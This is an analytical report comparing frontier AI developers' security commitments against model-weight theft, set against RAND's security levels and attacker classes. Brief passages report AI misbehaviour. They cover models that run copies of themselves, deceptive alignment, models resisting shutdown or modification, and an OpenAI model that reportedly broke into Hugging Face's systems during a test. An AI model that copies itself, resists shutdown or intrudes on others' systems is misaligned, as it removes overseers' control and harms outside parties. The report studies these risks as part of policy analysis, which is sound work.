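Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that Google matched levels to thresholds to show where developers most need strong security. Google put AI research at the top because the uncontrolled spread of models with that capability could make it much harder for society to adapt to rapid progress. It also called security a collective-action problem, because one company's protection helps much less if a thief can get an equivalent model from a careless competitor.

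These levels look lower than those of 2024. In version 1.0, every level above the status quo was supposed to be roughly equal to RAND's level 3 or higher. Version 2.0 gave the weapons and cyber thresholds only RAND's level 2 and dropped the equivalent of level 5. Version 1.0 also had a review process for releasing dangerous models, called Deployment Level 2, which included Google's own Security Level 2, or about RAND's level 3 to 4. Version 2.0 extended a process derived from this one to all five misuse thresholds but gave three of them only RAND's level 2.

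However, Google did not lower the level for any threshold, because it had not assigned any in 2024. Its 2024 levels also matched RAND's only loosely. Google based the comparison on a RAND working paper, whereas later versions cite RAND's full report, and it may have overrated its own levels. Its 2024 level 1, which it equated roughly with RAND's level 3, did not stop an approved employee acting alone from reaching the weights. Google now lists measures against this as part of RAND's level 3. The protection it intended for level 1 may therefore have been closer to RAND's level 2.

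Google made a substantive change by removing two thresholds. One covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Google explained in a footnote that most of the advanced risk was covered by a new section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. It judged SL2 adequate for misuse of such a model.

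The other was a biological threshold for models that help people with doctorates develop new biological threats. Version 1.0 also had a threshold for models that help non-experts develop known ones. Google replaced both with a threshold about low-resourced actors, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google justified SL2 by saying that low-resourced actors are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat. That argument would have been much harder to make for the expert threshold, because a state weapons programme would have more reason to steal a model that helps trained biologists invent pathogens than one that teaches beginners.

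For the cyber thresholds, Google argued instead that a stolen model could allow large-scale attacks but defences might also improve, so the overall harm from a theft was ambiguous and did not justify security that would hold back innovation. Google did not mention insiders or states as possible thieves in the table of thresholds, so readers had to look up RAND's definitions to learn that SL2 excludes both.

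### Version 3.0: the same levels with later triggers

In version 3.0, Google kept the existing levels and assigned level 2 to its new manipulation threshold. It renamed "RAND SL 2" to "Security level 2", but a footnote gives the new label the same meaning.

Google did change when level 3 applies. In version 1.0, the acceleration threshold covered a model that *could* significantly speed up AI research if a laboratory used it widely, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 covered a model that *can accelerate or has accelerated* AI progress substantially, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Since version 3.0, the model must *have been used* to accelerate progress substantially, and Google no longer gives a figure.

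Suppose Google finishes a model in January, and tests suggest it could double the pace of research. Google's teams take a year to adopt it, so progress speeds up only in December. Under version 2.0, Google would have recommended level 3 security from January, but under version 3.0 the recommendation might not apply until December. Until then, the model might have only level 2 security, if it had reached a misuse threshold. A rival laboratory that stole the weights in March could start using them immediately.

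Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment. Measuring a speed-up that has already happened has some merit, since predictions from test scores can be badly wrong. Google also argued that it can use information about its own progress because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. Its alert thresholds should also prompt a response before a model reaches the critical threshold. But these points mainly support the new definition as a way of measuring acceleration, and are weaker reasons for delaying security, which has to be in place before a theft.

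The cyber threshold also became harder for outsiders to check. Version 2.0 had one threshold for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations and another for help with high-impact attacks. The second required costs to fall by a factor of ten or more. Google merged the two into one threshold for "sufficient uplift" to add severe harm, which gives no figure.

However, Google was more open about attackers. It acknowledged for the first time that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but still recommended a security level that would not stop them. It also widened the weapons threshold from actors with low resources to those with low to medium resources. Because of this change, Google qualified its earlier claim that such actors were unlikely to steal a model, writing that they were unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the level of RAND's OC3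 groups. This was the first time Google used an attacker class to justify a security level.

Google's commitments about what happens if security isn't ready became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. In 2024, Google promised that it "would" pause or take other steps. In version 2.0, it said only that its response "may" include a pause, and version 3.0 has no equivalent sentence. But Google also removed version 2.0's warning that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols.

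Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with a different part of the revision, the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it. Google called its approach to this risk illustrative and assigned no security level to the risk's thresholds.

### Versions 3.0 and 3.1 line by line

In version 3.1, Google raised the level for all three misuse thresholds from 2 to 2+ but barely changed its explanations. It added "unauthorized modification" to the dangers in the weapons row, slightly reworded that row's reference to OC3, and added a hyphen in the manipulation row.

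The cyber explanation is identical in both versions, which is odd because it is meant to justify recommending nothing stronger. In September 2025 Google argued that automated defence and social adaptation made levels above 2 unnecessary, and in April 2026 it used the same sentence to argue against levels above 2+. Perhaps Google thinks the extra measures would slow innovation too little for its objection to apply, or perhaps it has become more worried about theft. Either would be a reasonable ground for the change, but neither appears in the table.

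The levels and explanations for the two AI research thresholds stayed the same. Only the footnotes changed, so that levels 3 and 4 now build on the measures of level 2+ instead of level 2. This adds little to their stated coverage, because RAND's SL3 is already meant to defend against insiders and criminal syndicates.

According to Google's change log, the new level is there "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats". This wording makes the old coverage sound narrower than it was, because the earlier text already offered some protection against non-state actors. RAND's SL2 aims to stop most attacks by a lone professional hacker with up to $10,000, who is usually a non-state actor. Google added protection against non-state groups with more money and people.

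The addition of insiders was a bigger change. Version 3.0 does not mention them, and RAND's definition of SL2 leaves them out. Google's examples of level 2 measures, such as managing access and detecting suspicious activity, would have hindered a dishonest employee, but stopping one was not part of the level's goal. Previously, Google covered insiders only at the AI research thresholds, and only by implication, through RAND's definitions of levels 3 and 4.

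It is unclear from this how much Google's actual security changed in April 2026, since Google may already have had many of the 2+ measures in place. But the minimum it recommends to the whole industry certainly changed. Google gives no further reason for the increase in the change log, though new legal duties in Europe and the United States may have influenced the wording.

Version 3.1 also extends the aim of the security measures from preventing the exfiltration of weights to preventing their unauthorised modification as well. Someone who secretly alters a model could do harm without copying it, for example by training it to write flawed code for certain customers. But RAND designed its 2024 levels for theft, so a RAND number is a poor guide to how well a developer protects its weights against tampering. Google is clearer about tampering at 2+, where its extra measures against insiders and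 well-resourced non-state actors include reviewing training data for signs of it.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI member's review, notes that this was the only version Google released without a press release. It also objects that Google does not explain how "severe" harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons differs in practice from the "significant" harm of the new tracked threshold. That distinction determines when the new protection starts, because Google recommends RAND level 2+ at the severe threshold and no RAND level at the tracked one. A model that could help someone carry out an attack killing dozens of people might fall under either threshold.

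## xAI, Anthropic and smaller developers: policies that name kinds of attacker

xAI, which develops the Grok models, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe potential thieves in ordinary words, where Google DeepMind gives a number on RAND's scale. Throughout 2025 xAI used a single phrase, "a motivated non-state actor". Anthropic kept two lists, one of attackers its security had to stop and one of attackers it did not. Both companies rewrote their policies in 2026.

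### xAI's claim about theft

Four xAI texts published between February 2025 and June 2026 deal with the theft of its models.

| Text | Attackers named | What xAI claims | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Risk Management Framework, February 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | It intends to implement sufficient security | None |
| Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | As above | It has implemented sufficient security | None |
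| Frontier AI Framework, December 2025 | As above | As above | Three controls |
| Frontier AI Framework, June 2026 | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and "other foreseeable actors" | It will keep a document naming the attackers its measures are designed to protect against | The same three controls, a US government standard and outside audits |

In the draft, xAI (2025) wrote that it intended to implement security standards "sufficient to prevent Grok from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor". The draft applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. xAI planned to publish a revised version within three months but took six.

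In the August version, xAI (2025) changed "intend to implement" to "has implemented". It also replaced "Grok" with "critical model information", which could include training methods as well as weights. xAI may well have improved its security a great deal in the six months since February, but it did not describe what it had done in that time, and it cited no audit, penetration test or outside review in its section on information security.

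xAI (2025) repeated the claim in December, in a renamed document that it wrote to comply with California's new law on frontier AI. This time it listed three practices: encrypting the weights, limiting access according to each person's role, and monitoring in real time for unauthorised transfers. RAND already asks for some form of all three at SL2, so they don't show that xAI could defeat a criminal syndicate. It would have been more informative to know whether one xAI engineer can copy the weights without a colleague's approval.

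xAI's claim is also bolder than RAND's own definitions, because xAI left out hedges such as "likely" and "most".

### Who counts as a motivated non-state actor

The words "motivated" and "non-state" don't indicate what an attacker can do. They could describe a student dabbling in hacking (OC1), a freelance professional (OC2) or a well-funded crime syndicate (OC3). A few non-state groups may be even more capable, since Anthropic estimated in its policy that about ten have resources or backing on the scale of a state. If xAI meant that no non-state actor could steal its models, it was claiming at least SL3 protection, but SL2 might be enough if it meant a typical hacker.

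The phrase arguably covers xAI employees who act alone, since they are literally non-state actors. But xAI did not mention insiders as possible thieves in its security section until 2026, and readers could just as easily have taken the phrase to mean outsiders.

The phrase names only non-state attackers, which implies that xAI was not claiming to stop intelligence services. xAI never said this outright or gave a reason for it, whereas Google DeepMind explains why it thinks weaker protection is acceptable at each threshold. xAI also didn't promise stronger security for more dangerous models, and the same sentence applied regardless of what Grok could do.

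Theft of a model's weights would also undo most of the safety that xAI measures. Both the August and December texts required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release. xAI achieves this by training Grok to refuse and by running filters on users' conversations. Neither safeguard would stop someone who stole the weights, so the 1-in-20 figure applies only while xAI controls them. In 2025, xAI offered only a sentence or two to show that it would keep that control.

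Since August 2025 xAI has also tried to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers, or on the reasoning that model writes out before answering. Distillation requires no break-in, and xAI says it can reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power than the original model needed. xAI does not name the attackers it has in mind. The most likely are rival AI companies with ordinary customer accounts. RAND's classes describe these companies poorly because they don't need hacking skills to do this.

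### xAI adds insiders and states

In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped the "motivated non-state actor" sentence from its security section. It now promises to maintain a "documented Security Goal", the term used in the EU's Code of Practice, and to review it at least once a year. In this goal, xAI will identify the attackers its measures are designed to protect against, including sophisticated non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored actors.

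This covers many more attackers and, read literally, includes OC5, which no developer can reliably stop today. But xAI now claims less about its defences against each attacker. Until June it said its security was sufficient to prevent a theft, and it now says only that it designs its measures with certain attackers in mind. A company can design its defences against a foreign intelligence service and still expect them to fail. xAI does not say which state operations it hopes to withstand, and "other foreseeable actors" does not rule anyone out.

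The new text is arguably weaker on criminal gangs, since xAI no longer asserts that a gang would fail, but the old assertion had little support. A Security Goal could be more useful if xAI published it with some detail about each attacker's resources.

The supporting evidence has improved. xAI says it based its security standards on NIST 800-171, a set of US government requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. It also cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over several months. The auditor can confirm, for example, that former employees lose their access promptly. These audits are evidence of good practice, but they don't show how the controls would fare against ten skilled attackers working for several months. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counts xAI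 among five developers that have published fuller frameworks, but finds that they sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits" and quantitative thresholds.

xAI has changed its name since. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated August, explains that SpaceXAI is a trading name of xAI LLC. The card has sections on cyber and biological abilities, jailbreaks and refusals, but none on protecting the weights. By October the company was calling itself SpaceXSI in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). The June framework carries the older name, xAI.

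### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic built its policy around its own AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes ASL-2 security as likely to thwart most "opportunistic attackers", a term close to RAND's title for OC2. ASL-3 protects against theft by non-state adversaries and ASL-4 against theft by "state-level adversaries". Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

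These labels are about as vague as xAI's. For ASL-3, however, Anthropic also listed which groups were in scope and which were not. Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts at theft by those in scope. The RAND classes in this table are approximate because Anthropic did not supply them.

| Attacker | ASL-3, version 2.2 | Approximate RAND class |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, who hack for political causes | In scope | OC1 to OC3 |
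| Criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime | In scope | OC2 to OC3 |
| Terrorist organisations | In scope | Up to OC3 |
| Corporate espionage teams | In scope | OC3 |
| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | In scope | Below OC3, whose insider has significant access |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | In scope | Unclear, because Anthropic describes a technique and not a budget |
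| Employees with access to those systems | Out of scope | OC3 |
| Insiders whom a state has compromised | Out of scope | OC4 or OC5 |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | Out of scope | OC4 or OC5 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new attacks | Out of scope | Around OC4 |

Except in how it treats insiders, ASL-3 roughly matches RAND's SL3. Anthropic's lists are more informative than the label "non-state" because they show where the category ends. A very rich criminal group might be out of scope, and a government might be in scope if it puts little effort into the attack.

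The boundary for governments is not entirely clear. Anthropic included state programmes that use untargeted techniques, and explained that this meant no "novel attack chains". An attack chain is the series of steps that gets an intruder from the outside to the target, and a novel one often exploits flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Suppose a state agency sends fake job offers to fifty Anthropic engineers, with well-known malware attached. This could be out of scope because it targets Anthropic specifically, or in scope because the technique is old. When Anthropic put the standard into effect, it wrote that state threats were out of scope except those without novel attack chains. That wording would put the fake job offers in scope.

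Anthropic excluded the targeted state programmes and the ten richest groups because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is persuasive for the threshold that was the main reason for requiring ASL-3, which concerned weapons help for people with an undergraduate science degree, since a state weapons programme already employs better scientists. But it ignores the risk that others might get the model from the thieves.

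The estimate of ten groups may also be out of date. xAI writes in its June 2026 framework that frontier models already give meaningful help with developing exploits, and that this lowers barriers for less sophisticated attackers. More criminal groups may therefore be able to develop new attack chains without a state's resources. These groups would still be in scope under Anthropic's wording, which excluded only groups with both the ability and the resources. Anthropic would then need stronger defences than in 2025 to meet the same wording.

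### The insider amendment of May 2025

In its change log, Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.2 of the policy as a "minor revision" to a footnote. Before 14 May 2025, the only insiders ASL-3 explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders with no connection to a state.

The size of the change depends on what "sophisticated" means. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic insider risk", which it defined as the risk from insiders who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. Because this definition is based on access and has little to do with skill, a researcher who uses those systems every day isn't a basic risk, even if they only plan to copy the files onto a hard drive. "Internal employees" remained on the list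 of attackers in scope, but the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights were no longer covered.

RAND's SL3 aims to stop insiders with significant access, so ASL-3 offered less protection against them than SL3, which it otherwise resembles. ASL-3 also offered less than Google DeepMind has recommended since April 2026, because Google's level 2+ adds measures against insiders without excluding those with access to the weights.

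Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it for the first time. The same month, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presented Claude Opus 4 as the first model Anthropic had released under ASL-3, which the company applied as a precaution without having determined that the model needed it. Anthropic may have realised while preparing that it could not honestly claim to stop a well-placed insider, and it is better for a company to correct such a promise than to break it. But a company that can narrow a standard shortly before having to meet it is not very tightly bound by it.

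Anthropic's controls may have been stronger than its stated coverage suggests. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security that included several measures against the people it later excluded. Staff would need another person's authorisation to access the weights, and the access would be temporary. Researchers would have tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to have outside testers simulate an insider attack. If it did all this, a dishonest researcher would have faced serious obstacles, though Anthropic did not promise that they would be enough.

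A dispute over the amendment shows how categories of attacker can overlap. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* rejects the view that the amendment put its scenario out of scope, and quotes the list of attackers that remained in scope, including corporate espionage teams. An employee of a cloud company that runs servers for an AI developer might be able to reach the systems that process the model weights. If this person stole the weights for the cloud company, they could count as a corporate spy, whom Anthropic promised to stop, or as a sophisticated insider, whom it did not. Anthropic's lists don't specify which label takes priority. Using a number on RAND's scale would not settle every such case either, but RAND puts industrial spies and insiders who act alone in the same class.

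### Anthropic and theft by states

Anthropic also changed which models it would protect from states. In its October 2024 policy, it set one threshold for models that could either do the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security for these models but expected to need a higher standard that would protect against state-level adversaries, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration".

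In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two. A model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work now required ASL-3 security, with no mention of a higher standard. Only a model that could cause dramatic acceleration required ASL-4. The split was natural, since Anthropic had already singled out dramatic acceleration as the more serious case. But for a model that could replace junior researchers, it narrowed the expected protection from states to non-state groups, even though a state-backed AI laboratory might want such a model very much.

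Even so, Anthropic asked for more security at the acceleration threshold than Google DeepMind, which recommends only level 3. Anthropic required at least ASL-4 and thought it might need something stronger. The comparison is rough because the two companies define acceleration differently and Anthropic had not yet specified what ASL-4 security would consist of.

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite. It now also publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across its deployed models. Readers may therefore need to check several documents, instead of one footnote, to learn which thieves Anthropic plans for.

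*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the announcement, reports that Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher ASL requirements on its own. It cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against state-level actors is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. RAND made that judgement about SL5 but not about SL4, which is also meant to stop state operations. RAND's report is therefore good evidence that Anthropic could not promise to stop the most determined states, but weaker evidence that it could not promise to stop any state.

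In three smaller updates between April and May 2026, Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold, revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Anthropic mentions neither the ASL-3 lists nor the insider exclusion in its log entries for the 2026 versions, so the two lists are safest to read as its position from May 2025 to February 2026. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits, but wants it to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

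### G42, Magic, NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver

METR found provisions on securing model weights in the policies of four smaller or less prominent developers: G42 of Abu Dhabi, the coding start-up Magic, the Canadian company Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Naver's policy has no such provisions, so it has no attacker coverage to place on RAND's scale.

These companies' capability thresholds describe people who would misuse a model. G42 is concerned about "an individual with only introductory biology experience", and Magic about a "non-expert malicious actor" who makes a pandemic virus with a model's help. Neither description fits on RAND's scale, because a person's knowledge of biology doesn't show whether they could break into a company. Cohere and NVIDIA focus more on risks in particular fields of use. METR lists malware among the malicious uses that Cohere covers, and "cyber offense" among NVIDIA's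 risks. These are kinds of harm, and they don't show whether either company plans for a lone hacker or an intelligence service.

### Categories compared with RAND's classes

One advantage of categories over RAND's classes is that they give some idea of what would happen after a theft. RAND puts a criminal syndicate, an industrial spy and an angry employee in OC3. But the syndicate might sell the weights, the spy would probably give them to one company, and the employee might post them online. For a model that helps novices make weapons, the employee could be the most dangerous of the three. A developer that names kinds of attacker can explain which of these outcomes it most wants to prevent.

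Categories of attacker may also stay useful for longer than budget figures. RAND's figures become less reliable as AI tools make attacks cheaper, whereas a developer that has promised to stop organised criminals has to keep up with what those criminals can do, however little they spend.

However, knowing an attacker's category does little to help a developer choose defences. Suppose ten skilled hackers attack a developer, first for their own profit and later under contract to a foreign government, using the same tools both times. The same defences would stop both attacks, but xAI's 2025 wording clearly covers the first and may not cover the second.

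The same problem makes broken promises hard to identify. After a theft, investigators often can't establish who paid for it, and a company that promised only to stop non-state actors could suggest a government was responsible. Anthropic's test of whether an attack chain was novel is somewhat easier to apply, because investigators may be able to reconstruct the intruder's methods without knowing who the intruder worked for. A developer could also set a limit for each category of attacker, for example by promising to stop criminal groups that spend up to $1 million and employees who have direct access to the weights but no outside help. Outsiders could then compare the promise with RAND's classes and still see which attackers the company was worried about.

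## OpenAI: external and internal adversaries without a stated level

OpenAI does not cite a level on RAND's scale or list the groups it plans to stop. Its main safety framework refers only to "external and internal adversaries", which distinguishes attackers by where they start but not by how capable they are. Since 2023 OpenAI has described its security controls in more detail, but it has said little more about the attackers it wants to stop.

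| Date | Text | Attackers named in connection with security | Security described |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, beta | None | Hardening against exfiltration at "high" risk |
| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | "External and internal adversaries" | Six groups of practices at High; nothing specified yet for Critical |
| May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | Insiders | Encryption, approval by several people, limited interfaces, outside audits |
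| August and September 2026 | Announcements about the Astra model | Malicious users and the model itself, but no thief | Stricter isolation, monitoring, encryption and access controls |

### The beta framework of December 2023

OpenAI published a beta of its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk, both before and after safeguards. By the time a model reached "high" before safeguards, OpenAI would harden its security to prevent anyone from exfiltrating the model to get around the safeguards. It might limit access to the weights and important research secrets to a short list of people, put those people through a strict approval process, and run the model only in restricted environments.

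OpenAI did not name an attacker in this requirement. The measures mostly limit staff access, which suggests OpenAI had insiders in mind. But they don't show whether it was planning for an angry engineer or one recruited by an intelligence service. OpenAI left it to its own security team to assess what was needed.

### Version 2: one standard for every High model

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower grades and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI applies these thresholds to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

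OpenAI requires the same security at all three of its High thresholds and describes it in Appendix C.3. Google DeepMind recommends a higher level for models that accelerate AI research than for those that help with weapons. The likely thieves seem to differ between these two kinds of model. At OpenAI's High threshold for biology, a model helps novices create known threats, and a state weapons programme hardly needs that help. At the High threshold for self-improvement, a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A rival laboratory, or a government that supports one, would have good reason to steal such a model.

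Security is also the only safeguard that OpenAI requires at High for self-improvement, whereas the other two areas require protection against misuse as well. OpenAI explains that it will need large investments in safety and security by the time a model reaches Critical, so it must have made significant progress at High. This is a sensible reason to start early, but in giving it OpenAI doesn't specify which thieves the security should stop before Critical.

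A single standard does have a practical advantage if OpenAI keeps all its most capable models on the same systems, because securing those systems for the most sought-after model also protects the others. OpenAI also requires appropriate security while it is still developing a High model, which matters because attackers can steal a model before its release.

### The practices required at High

OpenAI writes in C.3 that its practices are "designed to protect against external and internal adversaries". This phrase doesn't exclude any attacker, so the practices are more informative. OpenAI requires layered defences, including physical security, separate networks and encryption. It follows "zero trust" principles, which means that systems check every request, even those from inside the company's network. Staff get only the access their jobs require, and they log in from managed devices with more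 than one form of identification. OpenAI also vets suppliers, tests its software for weaknesses, pays outsiders who report flaws, and has staff on call around the clock to respond to incidents.

Most of this resembles RAND's lists for SL1 and SL2, with some elements of SL3. The wording is loosest on whether one employee can get at the weights alone, which matters a great deal for defending against insiders. OpenAI says access to models "may require additional approvals", but is firmer that several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure. Taken literally, the text might require an engineer to get a colleague's approval to reconfigure a server but not to copy the model stored on it. OpenAI's actual rules may well be stricter.

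It is also slightly unclear how binding the list is. The appendix opens by calling its contents illustrative, but C.3 says OpenAI "will require" these practices for High models. The sentence in C.3 is more specific, so it should probably take precedence.

OpenAI judges internally whether the protection is enough. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in some cases where a competitor has released a comparable model without them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising a risk means in practice. For theft, such a requirement would have to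 include some idea of the thief's abilities, which C.3 does not give.

### What general security standards certify

OpenAI says its practices align with frameworks "such as ISO 27001, SOC2, NIST SP 800-53, and FedRAMP". Following these frameworks is evidence that a company manages its security competently, but none of them specifies how strong an attacker the company can withstand.

| Standard | What it is | How it sets the bar |
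|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | An international standard for managing information security, with certificates from outside auditors | The company assesses its own risks and selects controls to match |
| SOC 2 | An accountant's report on a company's controls; a Type II report covers several months | The company designs controls to meet general criteria, and the auditor tests whether they work as described |
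| NIST SP 800-53 | A US government catalogue of security and privacy controls | Users choose controls, often starting from a baseline based on how much harm a breach would do |
| FedRAMP | A US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies | Outside assessors test the service, with requirements that rise with the potential harm |

Suppose two AI developers apply for an ISO 27001 certificate. The first decides that its main risk is a lone hacker who wants customer data, and installs controls to match. The second expects a foreign intelligence service to bribe its staff, and spends a hundred times as much on security. Both can pass, because both have assessed their risks, chosen controls and followed their own procedures. The certificate shows that each company has a working process, but not which one prepared for spies.

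The two American government standards come closer to stating an attacker level, because their baselines become stricter as the stakes rise. But they grade the harm a breach would cause rather than the attacker's strength. Hospital records, for example, might need strong protection because a leak would harm patients, even if no government wants to steal them. Harm and attacker strength often go together, since valuable targets attract capable attackers, but the baselines don't include a budget or team size to compare with RAND's classes.

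A company can draw on a catalogue of controls and be at almost any level on RAND's scale. Thiergart and colleagues based their draft standard for SL5, RAND's highest level, on a NIST catalogue, but had to add a good deal to it. "Align with" is a weaker claim still, because a company can align its practices with a standard without an outside body confirming that it meets the standard.

A company chooses which systems an audit covers. It may include the service its customers use but leave out the research clusters where it trains new models, even though those clusters may matter more for preventing the theft of weights.

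These standards still offer some defence against theft. Intruders often get in through ordinary failures, such as an unpatched server, and regular audits catch many of these. An audit is therefore fairly good evidence of protection against opportunistic attackers but, as with xAI's audits, much weaker evidence of protection against more capable ones.

### The threat models that OpenAI keeps to itself

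OpenAI has almost certainly identified the attackers it defends against more precisely than it says publicly, because C.3 of its framework requires security threat models, which are analyses of who might attack a system and how. These must cover external and internal threats, identify the weaknesses and routes of attack that could give someone access to a frontier model, and inform where OpenAI puts its controls. OpenAI must also update them as threats change.

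The method OpenAI describes for choosing safeguards would be hard to follow without deciding how strong the attacker is. Staff identify plausible ways harm could occur, find a safeguard for each, and then choose how to measure the safeguard's effectiveness and what score it has to reach. OpenAI says its method for security controls is similar. For example, an engineer might copy a model to an outside server. The safeguards might be requiring a colleague's approval and limiting outgoing traffic. OpenAI could test them by giving a red team an engineer's account and seeing whether it gets the model out. But the result depends on whether the team has two people for a week or ten people for six months, so OpenAI has to choose the attacker's resources before it can run a meaningful test.

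OpenAI is more open about how it might test its defences against misuse. The appendix has a table of safeguards against malicious users with possible tests for each, including red-teaming that measures "success per resources", or the resources an attacker needs to succeed. It has a similar table for misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. C.3 has no such table for thieves, although the same measure would work well for theft.

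Version 2 requires OpenAI to publish summaries of security findings and important audit measurements from time to time, along with information about its safeguards for models above High. OpenAI may redact or shorten the safeguards information to protect safety or intellectual property, and it does not promise to publish the threat models. An older OpenAI post, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, has a "Threat Model" section, but its few paragraphs can't replace the detailed analysis that C.3 requires.

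### The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document supplements version 2 of that framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists security measures in a short chapter, under four headings that match those in the EU's Code of Practice. The first covers model weights, which OpenAI protects with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as approval by more than one person. The second covers the software interfaces through which staff work with a model's parameters. OpenAI limits who can use these interfaces and how fast, and monitors their use. Under the third heading, insider threats, OpenAI screens and trains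 employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and runs models in sandboxes that block most outgoing connections by default. The fourth, security assurance, covers red teams, penetration tests and audits.

This is clearly a better description of controls than version 2 gave. Version 2 said that access to models "may" require approval by several people, and OpenAI now gives such approval as an example of how it protects its weights. This approval, the restricted interfaces and the measures against insiders bring the list closer to RAND's SL3. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether several people must approve all access to the weights or only some, and an exception for a few senior researchers would leave a large gap.

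Insiders are the only attackers with their own heading in OpenAI's security chapter. The chapter does not mention foreign governments, criminal groups or industrial spies, and it doesn't distinguish an employee who acts alone from one who works for a state. OpenAI says its security programme protects model weights, training data and customer data from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", which are outcomes that any kind of attacker could cause.

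The standards OpenAI cites have changed a little. It now cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, a firmer claim than "align with". It also cites three related ISO standards, but these cover cloud services and the handling of personal data, so they add little on model theft. It no longer cites NIST SP 800-53 or FedRAMP, though it may still follow both.

The same chapter applies to every model the framework covers. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but it does not match the tiers to levels of security. At the second cyber tier a model gives substantial help to small organisations, and at the third it can attack well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI may protect models at the third tier more strongly against theft than those at the second, but it says in the chapter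 only that it allocates resources according to risk.

OpenAI describes this document as a public summary of the fuller framework it maintains for the EU's Code, so the fuller text may name attackers that the summary leaves out. OpenAI gives slightly more detail in a security paper for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments. There it lists insider threats, supply chains and "advanced cyber risks" among the things its measures address, and says these measures become stronger as its models become more capable. "Advanced" may refer to skilled attackers, and perhaps to states.

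### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI did not define the security that a Critical model would need. It wrote that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard, and that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

The first such model was Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities, and that it was introducing stricter controls and pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

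OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks, partly because another of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, though smaller runs continued. OpenAI also wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and needed an approach that went beyond the current one. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this as a rewrite.

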